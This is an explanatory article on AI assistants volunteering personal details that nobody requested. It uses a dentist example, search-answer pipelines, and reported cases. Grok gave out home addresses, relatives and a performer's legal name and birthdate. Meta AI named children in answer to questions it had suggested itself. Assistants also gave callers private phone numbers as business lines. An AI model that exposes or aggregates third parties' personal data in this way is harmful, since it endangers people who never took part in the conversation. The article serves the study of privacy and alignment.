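# When AI assistants answer more than was asked and add personal details nobody requested

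## What does it mean for an assistant to answer more than was asked about a person?

An AI assistant is a program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, which writes text piece by piece by predicting what should come next. The model learned to do this from an enormous body of existing text. Many assistants can also search the web, keep facts about a user between conversations, and open the user's files or email.

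Assistants often write more than the question calls for. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025) marked up 500 answers from ten models, span by span, and found that the core answer made up about 42% of the text. Roughly 21% was additional information; their example is an answer that names Paris as the capital of France and then calls it a center of art and culture. Another 18% was irrelevant, and the rest was explanation, repetition and politeness. They were studying how to save energy, and their models were mostly small ones that are now old, so the exact shares are weak evidence about the assistants of late 2026.

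Over-answering means giving information that the question didn't ask for and a good answer doesn't need. An extra sentence about Paris takes only a second to read, but an extra sentence about a person raises different concerns. Data protection law calls the person described by a piece of information the data subject. In a conversation with an assistant, the data subject may well be someone other than the user who has no idea the conversation is happening. An unrequested personal detail is a fact about an identifiable person that the user did not ask for and the answer does not need.

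### The dentist's Saturday

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether a dentist's practice opens on Saturday. A good answer needs both the opening hours and the practice's rule that Saturday patients must book. While looking these up, the assistant also finds five personal facts about the dentist: a home address, an age, a divorce filing, the children's school, and a political donation. All five are true and appear on public web pages.

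The user asked for the opening hours. They are barely personal, although for a dentist who works alone they show where a named person will be on Saturday morning.

The user asked only whether the practice opens, but they also need to know the booking rule. A bare "yes" would be correct, but it would send them across town to a receptionist with no free slot. So answering only the literal question can't be the right standard, and any fix for over-answering that also removes the booking rule makes the assistant worse.

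The five personal facts were not requested and are not needed to get a tooth fixed. Facts of this kind are the main subject here. The home address is probably the most dangerous single fact, and it is the kind of detail that xAI's chatbot Grok gave out in a journalists' test. Joining scattered facts about one person into a profile that reveals more than each fact alone is called aggregation. In this case, a stranger could learn where the family lives and where the children spend their weekdays.

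Which case a fact falls into depends only on the question. A reporter who asks which local dentists gave money to a candidate, for example, has requested the donation. This is also why Poddar and colleagues' categories don't quite fit. They separate helpful additions from irrelevant text but don't depend on whom a sentence is about, so an annotator could defend putting the divorce filing under either.

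An added detail may also belong to a different person of the same name. If the divorce was another dentist's, the answer contains a falsehood about one person and possibly a disclosure about two. Something similar happened to the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac in December 2025, when a First Nation near Halifax cancelled his concert after reading a Google AI summary that wrongly called him a sex offender. MacIsaac said the material came from articles about a man with the same last name, as The Canadian Press reported in *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025). He sued Google for defamation in Ontario and ended the suit in August 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026).

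An assistant can avoid mix-ups like this with some effort. *Agentic Framework for Political Biography Extraction* (2026) describes a research system that had to write the biography of a Greek ambassador who shares his name with a physicist. The system ran 20 rounds of searches, got 245 results and kept 25, none of which were about the physicist. It told the two men apart by middle initial, birthplace, legal education and career history. To avoid confusing two dentists, an assistant may likewise have to read personal details that it should then leave out of the answer. The user sees those details only if the assistant includes them.

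### How a search answer is made

The assistant in the example would most likely produce a search answer, one written from web pages it has just retrieved. Older search engines returned a list of links and let the user choose among them. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines an answer engine as one that takes a question in ordinary language and returns a single written response whose claims cite web sources.

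First, the system rewrites the question. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically turns the user's words into one or more targeted queries, sends them to search providers, and may send narrower ones after looking at the first results. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, observed this by recording the data stream behind ChatGPT's website between March and July 2026. In runs where the queries were visible, two of the fast models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, never searched for the user's exact words. They usually sent one or two queries, while a slower model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, averaged almost 12 over about three rounds.

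Google calls its version of this step query fan-out. The model generates a set of related queries and runs them at the same time. In Google's example, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model might search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and how to prevent weeds. The user didn't ask about prevention, so the system has expanded the question before opening any pages. This is helpful for lawn care, but in the dentist example a similar expansion could turn a question about Saturday into searches for the dentist's name, reviews and background. Jiang and colleagues drew their 80 questions from a general collection, so their counts don't provide a rate for questions about people.

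During retrieval, the two Instant models collected about 19 and 23 main candidate pages per answer and cited around six. Jiang and colleagues put each question to these models 20 times, and more than 40% of the pages collected for a question appeared in only one run. A user could therefore get the divorce filing one day and not the next, and a tester who asks only once learns very little about the assistant.

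The model then reads what the search found, and products differ in how much of it they pass on. Jiang and colleagues saw snippets (short excerpts of each page) in ChatGPT's data stream, which leaves open whether the model also read whole pages. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that retrieves the full text of a page for Claude to work from, about 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) for an average page. If a local newspaper's profile of the dentist gives the opening hours in one paragraph and the children's school in another, Claude receives both. A version of the tool from February 2026 lets Claude first write and run code that keeps only the relevant parts of a page. Anthropic offers this as a way to save tokens, but it also keeps any personal details the code filters out, such as a divorce filing, from reaching the answer.

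Last, the model writes one text from all this material, under instructions from whoever built the system. Companies' instructions vary, but *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) includes a template that researchers use to imitate generative search engines. The template requires an "accurate and concise" answer and, a few lines later, one that is "informative, interesting, and engaging". A line with the Saturday hours meets the first requirement, but the second could lead the model to add the divorce because it is more interesting. The template also has a rule against using irrelevant search results, but the rule applies to whole results, and a relevant page about the practice can still contain irrelevant facts about its owner.

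### Other ways a detail can get in

Retrieved pages are the obvious source of the five facts, but there are three more.

One source of these details is the model's training data, which includes a great deal of personal information from the web. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from such data and gave models the text that came just before each. Pythia-6.9b, a small open research model, completed 13.6% of them exactly, and the smallest model in the same family completed 2.7%. Someone looking for a dentist wouldn't type that exact text, so the test is better evidence of what a model has stored than of what it adds unasked. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, explains that models hold statistical associations between people and facts, reconstruct unique details poorly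 for people who seldom appear in the data, and may make up attributes when the context is thin. A model is therefore more likely to invent details about a local dentist than to reproduce stored ones, and an age it gives from training data alone could easily be wrong.

Another source is persistent memory, the facts about a user that an assistant stores and can use in later conversations. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details that the user has told ChatGPT to remember from information that ChatGPT picks up from past chats. Since April 2025, OpenAI has also run a background process that automatically curates memories from the chat history. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. These memories are mainly about the user, but users also talk about other people. If someone once complained to an assistant about a dentist's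 messy divorce, the assistant may have stored that fact and be able to use it in a later answer, even if it never appeared on a public page.

Files and mail are the remaining source. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, describes how Google's Gemini can, with the user's permission, draw on Gmail, Google Photos and past chats. When a user wants restaurants near a hotel, the model searches recent emails for the trip and past restaurant reservations for the user's tastes. Google says the model is meant to avoid unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health, though it will discuss them if the user asks. This is close to a rule against unrequested personal details, but it covers the user's own data, and an inbox is full of other people's. Venkatachary also admits that the system mixes people up. It may take a brother's love of heavy metal for the user's own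 because the user bought the concert tickets, or mistake a mother for a grandmother. Such wrong-person errors can occur within a family even when the people don't share a name.

### Examples and ratings

A model can leave out a detail it has access to. Whether it does depends in large part on its training, and two kinds of training come after the model has learned to predict text.

To train a model on examples, developers collect prompts and good answers written by people or other models. They then adjust the model's internal numbers to make it more likely to produce those answers. The model learns the patterns in the answers as well as their content, including how long they are and what they leave out.

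When a model is trained on ratings, it writes answers, raters judge them, and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. The raters may be hired workers or ordinary users. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) note in *Position* that companies train on conversations in which a user clicked a thumbs-up or chose the better of two answers. A second model can also rate the answers, by scoring each one against written criteria or predicting what a human rater would have preferred.

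### Two directions of disclosure

An assistant can also disclose too much about its user to a third party. Suppose the same user has the assistant email the practice to book a Saturday visit, and the message mentions that the user has just lost a job. The receptionist didn't need to know that, and the user never asked the assistant to share it. The person harmed here is the user, who gave the instruction and may later see the sent message and complain, whereas the dentist gave no instruction and will probably never see the answer the user received.

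Mireshghallah and Li sort privacy incidents in much this way, by whose data comes out and who gets to see it. (They also cite contextual integrity, the theory that privacy is kept when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared.) They classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. Only 2.0% dealt with an assistant leaking its user's data through the tools and documents it works with, and 0.2%, or about three papers, dealt with gathering scattered public facts about a bystander. A language model did the sorting, with 96% accuracy on a sample of 50 that the researchers checked, so a count that small is rough. But the imbalance is large, and most of what researchers have measured is also about assistants revealing their own user's data, so rates from those tests can't be used to estimate the risk to the dentist. Even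 the three or so papers may not cover the dentist's situation, because Mireshghallah and Li treat the person who looks up a bystander's scattered facts as a malicious user, and the patient here only wants an appointment.

A single search can disclose personal details about both the user and the person they ask about. If memory is on, ChatGPT may add saved facts to the query it sends out. When a user who has said they are vegan and live in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, the query can become "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". OpenAI says it does not give search providers the user's account information or IP address, but the query still includes the preference. Similarly, if a user who once mentioned a fear of dentists asks about a particular dentist, the assistant could send a provider a search for sedation dentistry and get back results that mention the dentist's divorce.

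## What have assistants disclosed that nobody asked for?

Few cases are publicly documented. Most come from journalists' tests or from people who discovered that an assistant had been describing them. In many, the user had asked for the detail or the assistant had the wrong person, so only a handful clearly show an unrequested personal detail. Several of those involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. People can use Grok privately on its website or tag it in a post on the social network X, where everyone can read the reply.

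### Grok and home addresses

The news site Futurism ran the largest of these tests in December 2025. Harrison Dupré, in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*, describes how the site gave the free web version of Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures. Some prompts were just a name followed by the word "address". Ten answers gave a current home address, seven gave an old one, and four gave a work address. In about a dozen others, Grok returned addresses and other details for people other than the one Futurism had in mind. It flatly declined once. (These counts add up to 34, so either the dozen is approximate or two categories overlap.)

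Futurism asked Grok for people's addresses. Grok gave ten correct home addresses, but it also frequently added current phone numbers, email addresses, and lists of relatives with the relatives' own addresses. In one case, Futurism entered a first name, a last name and the word "address", and Grok returned the person's home address, a list of earlier addresses, a work address, an email address and a phone number. Another answer named several of the person's children.

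The answers about the wrong person also contain unrequested details. Grok often listed several people with similar names and their supposed addresses, then asked for more information to narrow the search. Asking was reasonable because many people can share a name, but Grok could have asked first. The namesakes' addresses were no use to someone looking for one particular person.

Twice, Grok showed two versions of its answer and asked the tester to choose between them. Both were lists of names, contact details and addresses, and one contained the real current address of the person Futurism was looking for. Companies can use such choices to train their models, and here either choice would have favored an answer that listed strangers' addresses. Futurism's test can't show whether xAI trained on such choices.

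According to Harrison Dupré, Grok searches the databases of people-search sites and cross-references them with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. That is plausible, although the article doesn't trace any address back to a page.

xAI did not respond to Futurism's request for comment. Its model card for Grok (a document in which a developer describes a model and its safeguards) promised filters that reject classes of harmful requests, but Harrison Dupré found that it didn't list requests for personal information among them. The terms of service do prohibit "violating a person's privacy", which is a rule for users. It would cover a stalker who asks for an address, but it does little about a chatbot that adds the children's names unasked.

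ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined comparable prompts and cited privacy, so the products do differ in how they handle requests for an address. But an assistant that refuses those requests might still mention an address while answering a harmless question, and Futurism's test didn't include harmless questions.

A few days before the test, Grok had given out an address to a much larger audience. Dave Portnoy, the founder of the media company Barstool Sports, had posted a photo on X of his vandalized front lawn, which showed an unusual mailbox but no address. A user tagged Grok, said they loved the mailbox, and asked "where is this at??" On November 29, 2025, Grok replied with a full street address in Florida. According to Wilkins, in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy's Home Address*, X's counter showed more than 1.3 million views, and the post was still up when he wrote.

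This case is harder to classify because the user did ask where the photo was taken, and a street address is one answer to that. But Grok gave the street and house number when the name of the town would have been enough for someone who liked the mailbox. Wilkins compared the address with Google Street View, which seemed to show the same yard. He left open the possibility that Grok had named a stranger's house, in which case it sent more than a million people the address of someone with no part in the conversation. He didn't establish where Grok got the address.

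### A performer's legal name

The clearest case also happened on X. Someone had posted a clip from a pornographic video without naming the performer, and another user asked Grok who she was and what her name was. Grok gave her stage name, Siri Dahl, then added her date of birth and legal name. Noelle Perdue reported this for the news site 404 Media in February 2026, and the site's podcast episode *Ring Is Just Getting Started* discussed the exchange that same month.

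Sam Cole, a co-founder of 404 Media, argues in the episode that a person with ordinary social skills would take a question about the woman's name as a request for the name she works under, which is the one a viewer needs to find more of her videos. That seems right, and the stage name alone would have been a complete answer. One could object that the question also covers her legal name, but even the loosest reading doesn't include her birthdate.

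Dahl had worked hard to keep her legal name and stage name apart. In the interview *Women have remade adult media and some people are very upset* (Sheffield), she says she had paid for data removal for four years. She says she had also searched about twice a week for 14 years to see whether the two names appeared together online, usually checking a hundred pages of results, and had never found them together. According to 404 Media, she wanted to protect her family, and performers in general hide their names because of the stigma and violence they face.

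Dahl dates Grok's post to January 20, 2026, and says she found out some time later. Once the name was public, people set up Facebook pages and X accounts under it and attached it to stolen copies of her videos. Others asked Grok what car she drove and where she lived. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1443* (2026) also records the impersonation accounts and the reposts, but it dates the incident to February 19. Dahl reported the post but couldn't get it taken down, so she took the story to 404 Media and agreed to let the site print her name. Many X users have since asked Grok directly for her legal name. Those answers are requested disclosures, and Grok now has many pages to draw on.

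Nobody has established where the name came from. When Dahl asked, Grok's answer was that it seemed to appear on sites that collect personal data, but the answer gave no source she could check. Sheffield guesses that the training data included a data broker's records. Cole mentions reports, which she couldn't confirm, that xAI trained Grok on legal documents. Dahl wonders whether the name came from the driver's license that X made her upload when she reported impersonators, though she has no evidence for this. She may have missed a page in her searches, but if they were as thorough as she says, no easily found page connected the two names, and Grok may have made the connection itself.

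She later tried to correct Grok and several other chatbots by telling them that her legal name was Polly Esther Pants and uploading a photo of herself holding a driver's license with that name on it. She says they accepted the new name in their conversations with her but kept citing the information already published online. Persuading an assistant in one conversation therefore doesn't necessarily change its answers to other people. Neither the podcast nor the interview mentions any explanation from xAI.

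### A question suggested by the assistant

In September 2026, Meta AI, the assistant built into Facebook and Instagram, identified a child in answer to a question it had suggested itself. A mother in Utah had posted a video of herself and one of her two young daughters singing in a car. The girl's face was visible, but the mother hadn't said her name, and she says none of her posts on the account named her children. When she went back to the video on Facebook, Meta AI suggested the prompt "Who's the child passenger?" She clicked it to see what would happen. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the answer named both daughters, including the one who wasn't in the video.

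Meta AI then suggested more questions. Clicking one about the daughters' ages produced an age breakdown and a timeline based on birthday posts and birth announcements. Most of this information came from relatives' posts over several years, including a grandmother's post about a newborn granddaughter. The mother had been cautious with her own account, but the assistant could still assemble a profile of the children from what the rest of the family had posted. This aggregation used only information from one company's platforms.

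The mother technically asked who the child was by clicking a prompt, but Meta's system wrote the question, and she hadn't shown any interest in the answer before seeing the question. If every clicked suggestion counts as a user's request, a company can make any detail count as requested by suggesting the question first. It makes more sense to treat the suggestion as part of the assistant's output. Even if the click does count as a request, the second daughter's name was unrequested, because the question was about the child in the car.

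The mother's own account and her screenshots are weaker evidence than a test others could repeat. But her case is unusual because the person who saw the answer was the children's mother, who could recognize at once that the details were correct and knew which relatives had posted them. A stranger who clicked on a similar suggestion would have had no reason to tell the family.

### Phone numbers that users did ask for

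In May 2026, Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that chatbots were giving out people's real phone numbers. Matt Novak, a journalist at Gizmodo, then tried five chatbots on himself. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) describes what happened when he asked for his own number.

| Chatbot | Response to the request for his number | Other details reported |
|---|---|---|
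| ChatGPT | Gave a real but old number and warned that it might not be current | Gave an old address when he asked for one |
| Gemini | Refused | Gave a work and a personal email address, both of which he has made public |
| Perplexity | Refused, even after repeated requests | Masked his email address but gave his user name on Signal, a messaging app |
| Claude | Refused, even after he said he had forgotten a number he'd once been given | None |
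| Grok | Refused, even after he claimed a life-or-death emergency | Recognized that he was asking for his own number |

Novak had asked for both the number and the address, so ChatGPT did not over-answer, but its apparent source was obscure. Both details appeared in a PDF of a request for government records that he had sent to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2016. Mireshghallah and Li report that deep research, a mode in which ChatGPT searches at length before it writes, found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment embedded in a web page's code. The user had asked for the cat's name, but it is a sensitive detail because people often use pets' names to recover passwords. An assistant that can find such facts on request can also come across them while looking for something else.

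The email addresses in Gemini's response were useful extra information, like the booking rule in the dentist example. Novak hadn't asked for them, but someone who wants to call a journalist is probably trying to get in touch, and he publishes the addresses for that purpose. Perplexity's choices are harder to explain, since it masked one way of contacting him and gave out another.

Grok's refusal came about five months after it had given Futurism ten current home addresses, and xAI may have changed something in between. But Novak, a journalist with a public profile, tested only one name and asked for a phone number, which is a different request from Futurism's. His result doesn't show that Grok would now withhold details about the private individuals in Futurism's test, or that it has stopped adding relatives to its answers.

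Guo's article also drew on research at the University of Washington. Yael Eiger, a doctoral student there, is studying with two collaborators how people can use chatbots to find personal information about individuals, according to the university's Security and Privacy Research Lab (*AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers*, 2026). One case from this reporting concerns a colleague's phone number. Accounts differ on whether the user asked for it, so it shouldn't count as an unrequested detail until someone produces the exact prompt.

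### Numbers that belong to someone else

Guo's other main case involves a software developer in Israel who, according to Novak's summary, began receiving customer service calls because Gemini was giving out his number. This is misattribution, because the callers wanted a company's support line and the assistant gave them a private person's number.

Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number* summarizes a November 20, 2026 report in the newspaper El País about a later, similar case in Spain. Between August and October, a 39-year-old engineer received at least eight calls and messages from people trying to reach businesses. The first came from a woman demanding a refund from an online pharmacy. She sent a screenshot in which Gemini Flash, a Google model, listed the engineer's number as the pharmacy's. Others wanted a laser treatment, a used bicycle or a delivery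 of mangoes. Gemini was the source in most cases where the source was known. ChatGPT was the source once, for a man looking for work as a cook.

The experts El País consulted disagreed about the cause. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thought the number might once have appeared on business pages and ended up in the systems' data. The engineer has had the number only since 2021 and suspects a company may have owned it before. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggested the models might have made it up. Language models are more likely to produce some sequences of digits than others, so they can invent the same number in answer to different questions. Google also told the newspaper that this was possibly a hallucination, meaning false information generated by a model. An ordinary web search for the number found nothing, which fits Hernández-Orallo's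 explanation somewhat better, although old pages may have disappeared.

In China, Doubao and other assistants generated supposedly fictional IDs for the messaging app WeChat, some of which belonged to real people. Strangers then sent those people friend requests, according to *AI-Generated WeChat IDs Lead to Privacy Breaches and Unsolicited Contacts* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. The entry's text is AI-generated, so it is a weak source for the details.

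These errors harm the user as well as the person whose number it is. The pharmacy's customer didn't get her refund, and one person who wrote to the engineer sent him their name, photo and details of a health treatment. Narrower answers would not have prevented any of this, because an assistant that gave only the phone number would still have sent the customer to the engineer. Misattribution calls for better fact-checking, and counting it as over-answering would make over-answering look like a larger problem than these cases can support.

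### Complaints about AI search

Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, reach far more people than most chatbots. The best-documented complaints about them concern false statements, such as those about the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. In June 2026, a Munich court ruled that AI Overviews are Google's own words and that the company is liable for false claims in them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*). The ruling helps people whom an overview has defamed, but an overview that gives a dentist's correct home address raises a different problem.

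One complaint does describe true details. In *The Ultimate Proof*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user says that an AI Overview linked their real name, old aliases, accounts on unrelated platforms and entries in security databases into one public profile. According to the post's title, this happened while Google's AI was summarizing something the user had written about AI profiling. If this is accurate, it would be a clear case of a search answer combining personal details nobody had asked for. But the account comes from a single user, and nobody appears to have confirmed it.

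The evidence about Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to X, is even thinner. In February 2025 Weibo began internal tests of DeepSeek's R1 model in its search feature. According to TechNode's *Weibo starts internal testing of DeepSeek R1 model for its intelligent search* (2025), the model analyzed current discussions on the platform and drew conclusions from them. Complaints about the AI search followed in April 2025. A tool that reads users' posts could plausibly combine one person's scattered remarks into a profile, much as Meta AI did with the family posts. But without the exact questions and answers, we can't tell from the complaints whether anyone had asked for such a profile or whether the details were right.

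### Why these cases don't give a rate

The Dahl case alone shows that an assistant can disclose private facts in reply to a question that didn't call for them. Futurism's test shows that Grok did so with ordinary people as well. Futurism's figures are little help in estimating how often this happens, because the site reports how many answers contained the address it had asked for but says only that the extra details came "frequently". Its 10 correct addresses out of 33, about 30%, give a rate for requested disclosures by one product in one week.

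The way the other cases came to light makes some products look worse than others. Grok's replies on X are public, so Dahl could find the post about her, and a journalist could count the views on Portnoy's address. If ChatGPT or Claude added a dentist's divorce to an answer in a private chat, the dentist would probably never know, and the user might not think it worth reporting. Grok may well over-answer more than its competitors, but it is prominent in this list partly because its replies are public. Cases are also more likely to come to light when they cause harm. If an assistant gives out a home address and nobody acts on it, the disclosure leaves no trace, but a newspaper eventually reported the calls and messages that the Spanish engineer kept getting.

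To get a usable rate of unrequested personal details, researchers would need to ask harmless questions about people who had agreed to take part, then count the details that the answers added. They would need to ask each question many times, because Jiang and colleagues found that the pages ChatGPT retrieves change so much from run to run. Eiger's research at the University of Washington is related, but it concerns people who set out to find private information with a chatbot, and they have requested what they get. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) is a systematic audit of Google's summaries. Its research questions cover when the summaries appear, how good their sources are, whether their claims match those sources, and how they affect publishers' business, but not whether they add personal details.

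## Is an unrequested personal detail a failure to do what the user wanted?

If a patient asks whether a dentist's practice opens on Saturday and the assistant also mentions the dentist's divorce, the problem is partly that the assistant did something the user didn't want. This suggests that assistants would stop adding such details if they were better at working out what users want. But that explanation leaves out the dentist's interests.

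### Intent alignment and the maxim of quantity

On this diagnosis, the assistant lacks what AI safety researchers call intent alignment. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano, who first proposed the definition in 2018, called a system intent aligned if it is "trying to do what we want it to do".

The word "trying" makes the definition narrow. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it believes its user likes them, but the user prefers oranges. Christiano would still call the assistant aligned, because it was trying to do what the user wanted and was mistaken about the user's taste. Knowing more about the user would make it a better assistant but not a more aligned one. An aligned assistant also tries to do what the user wants when deciding whether to ask a question first, weighing how unsure it is, how much the choice matters and how annoying the question would be.

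To apply this to the dentist, we need an account of how much information a person wants when they ask a question. The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known one in "Logic and Conversation", a 1967 lecture published in 1975. Grice argued that people in a conversation usually cooperate toward some purpose and expect one another to follow certain maxims. Under his maxim of quantity, a speaker should be as informative as the purpose requires, and no more. He compared this to helping someone repair a car. If they need four screws, you hand them four, rather than two or six.

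Grice judged informativeness by the purpose of the exchange, so his maxim of quantity allows the assistant to mention the practice's booking rule, which the patient needs to get an appointment.

Grice was less sure about the second half of the maxim. He noted that saying too much might only waste time, not breach cooperation. But he also saw that it could mislead, because listeners assume that a speaker had a reason for adding a fact and may supply one themselves. A patient who reads about the divorce next to the Saturday hours might wrongly conclude that the practice is about to close, even though everything in the answer is true.

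### When the user didn't want the extra facts

Suppose an assistant mentions a divorce when the patient didn't ask about it, and the patient finds this odd and scrolls past. The assistant has given more than was asked for, but whether this is a failure of intent alignment depends on why it added the detail.

The assistant may have taken a question about Saturday as a request for everything it could find about the dentist. Christiano's definition treats such a misreading as an honest mistake, as in the apples example, so the assistant would be aligned but bad at its job. Or it may have had a good idea of what the patient wanted and added the divorce anyway, because its training had rewarded fuller answers. In that case it was pursuing something other than what the patient wanted, so it was misaligned under Christiano's definition.

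Both assistants would write the same answer. A tester could try to tell them apart by giving the model the question and ten facts about the dentist, then asking which facts the patient would want. If the model leaves out the divorce here but includes it in its ordinary answers, ignorance of the patient's wishes is a poor explanation. The test wouldn't settle the matter, because a model can give the right answer when asked directly and still not use that information in an ordinary reply. It's also unclear what it means for a language model to try to do something, or how to separate a mistake about the user's wishes from a different aim. The difference still matters to a developer, who would need to teach the model more about what users want if it misreads requests, but change its rewards if it already reads them correctly.

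The intent account also doesn't easily explain why some unrequested details are worse than others. Suppose an assistant tells a patient where the dentist's children go to school, and tells someone who asked for the capital of France that Paris is a center of art. Almost everyone would think the first is worse, and the reason is its effect on the dentist's family. If only the user's wishes count, the two mistakes are equally bad, since neither user wanted the detail and each spent a couple of seconds reading it.

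### When the user is glad to have them

Now suppose the patient enjoys the gossip. The assistant correctly guessed what they would like to read, so by the standard of intent alignment it did well. The dentist is still harmed, perhaps more, because an interested reader is more likely to remember the divorce and repeat it. An assistant that became very good at predicting what its users enjoy would presumably learn that some of them enjoy gossip.

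A defender of the intent account can reply that users also have deeper wishes. Most patients probably don't want to hurt their dentist, and on reflection many would prefer that the assistant had left out the divorce. But a former spouse with a grudge wouldn't share that preference and might ask the same question about Saturday hours. The assistant usually can't tell who is asking, so if the dentist's protection depends on the user's good wishes, the dentist is least protected from the most dangerous users.

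Another reply is to consider what the company wants instead of what the user wants. Christiano's definition relates an AI to its operator, and the operator could be the company that built it. If OpenAI has instructed its models not to expose private information, then ChatGPT fails to do what OpenAI wants whenever it exposes some, even if the user is pleased. This reply works only because OpenAI adopted such a rule. The rule exists to protect people like the dentist, and somebody has to care about them before alignment with the company can protect them.

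The intent account explains the harm much better when an assistant reveals its own user's affairs. If the email that books the visit mentions that the patient lost their job, the patient is both the user and the person whose information is shared. Nearly anyone would say they hadn't wanted the assistant to share that, so paying closer attention to the user's wishes would prevent most of the harm. But training a model to keep its user's secrets by following the user's wishes may do little to protect third parties in search answers.

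### When the user needed a fact they didn't ask for

Sometimes an assistant should volunteer a personal fact. Suppose a homeowner asks an assistant to write a message accepting a roofing contractor's quote and agreeing to pay half in advance. While looking up the contractor's email address, the assistant finds a two-year-old court record showing that the contractor was convicted of fraud for taking deposits and never doing the work.

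The homeowner asked only for a message, but an assistant that writes a polite one and doesn't tell them about the conviction has given them less than they needed. The intent account explains this failure well. The homeowner wants a sound roof and doesn't want to lose the deposit, so an assistant trying to do what they wanted would warn them.

An unrequested personal detail is, by definition, one that the answer doesn't need, so the conviction doesn't count as one. But this definition depends on what an answer needs. The conviction and the divorce are both true, on public record and unasked for, and we still have to explain why only the conviction belongs in an answer.

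Much of the difference is in the harm done by leaving the fact out. If the assistant doesn't mention the contractor's fraud conviction, the homeowner will pay the deposit, because they have no reason to ask about fraud first. Patients who care about a dentist's politics can ask about donations, and the rest lose nothing by not hearing about them. The conviction also concerns how the contractor treated customers in the same trade the homeowner is hiring for, while the dentist's divorce has no bearing on dental care.

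Before giving the warning, the assistant must check that the record belongs to this contractor and not to someone with the same name, since a false report of fraud could do the kind of damage that the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac suffered. It should also check whether a court has overturned the conviction. A good warning would give the court and the date, link to the record, and mention any doubt about the match. It would leave out the contractor's home address and family, even if they appear in the same document.

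Many personal details are neither clearly relevant nor clearly irrelevant. A dentist's suspension for malpractice clearly belongs in an answer to someone choosing a dentist, but whether a drunk-driving arrest belongs is arguable. A contractor's conviction for shoplifting 20 years ago might interest some homeowners, though it has little bearing on how well the contractor can repair a roof. The assistant can't avoid the choice by asking first, because asking whether the user wants to hear about the dentist's divorce already discloses the divorce.

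Intent alignment therefore explains why unwanted facts make an answer worse for the user, and why silence about the fraud would be worse still. It can't explain why an assistant should hold back a detail that the user would enjoy but that would hurt someone else. For that, the assistant needs a rule or value that applies whatever the user wants.

### OpenAI's rule on private information

Some developers have put such rules in writing. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026) that frontier developers around the world have begun publishing descriptions of how they intend their models to behave, with little independent guidance on how to write them.

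OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the levels in order as root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come only from OpenAI, and nobody can override them in a conversation. Guidelines are defaults that are easily overridden.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec made protecting privacy a root rule (OpenAI, 2025). It instructed the assistant to decline requests for people's private or sensitive information, even if that information was already online. Whether something is private depends partly on context, and for public figures the assistant should provide facts that are generally public and unlikely to cause harm.

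In one of the sample conversations OpenAI used to illustrate the rule, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The assistant should give the contact details of the mayor's office, and OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation. When the user explains that they meant the mayor's personal cell phone, the assistant should decline, and it can offer the office number again or help the user get in touch through official channels.

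In another OpenAI example, a user who wants to propose a partnership to a firm called Acme asks for a list of everyone who works there, with email addresses, home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card details. The assistant should withhold the private items, even if they have leaked online, and suggest another way to start the conversation. OpenAI marks a flat refusal as a violation, along with a response in which the assistant collects names from LinkedIn, guesses email addresses, sends test messages to see which ones bounce, and then looks for home addresses on a map of Chicago property records.

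In both examples, the user asks for the private details. Read literally, a rule about responding to requests doesn't cover the dentist's home address, which the model adds to an answer about opening hours. A broader rule in the same version seems to cover it. That rule bars the assistant from generating restricted content, including sensitive personal data, unless it is transforming material the user supplied, for instance by translating a letter. It would be strange if a model could volunteer private details that it must refuse to give on request. Still, none of the privacy rule's examples shows a model adding such details unasked.

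In one example of a harmless addition, a user asks for a list of real estate agents who specialize in homes in Plano, Texas, and OpenAI's preferred answer includes the agents' contact information. The user didn't ask for the contact information, but it is useful in the same way as the public email addresses in Gemini's answer about the journalist Matt Novak.

### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI has since replaced this text with a version dated October 29, 2026, which it introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version is organized around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He reports that OpenAI's explanation of what root rules are for now puts more emphasis on the exposure of private personal information and less on physical harm. He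 thinks this is a bad change, though most of the important elements are in both versions.

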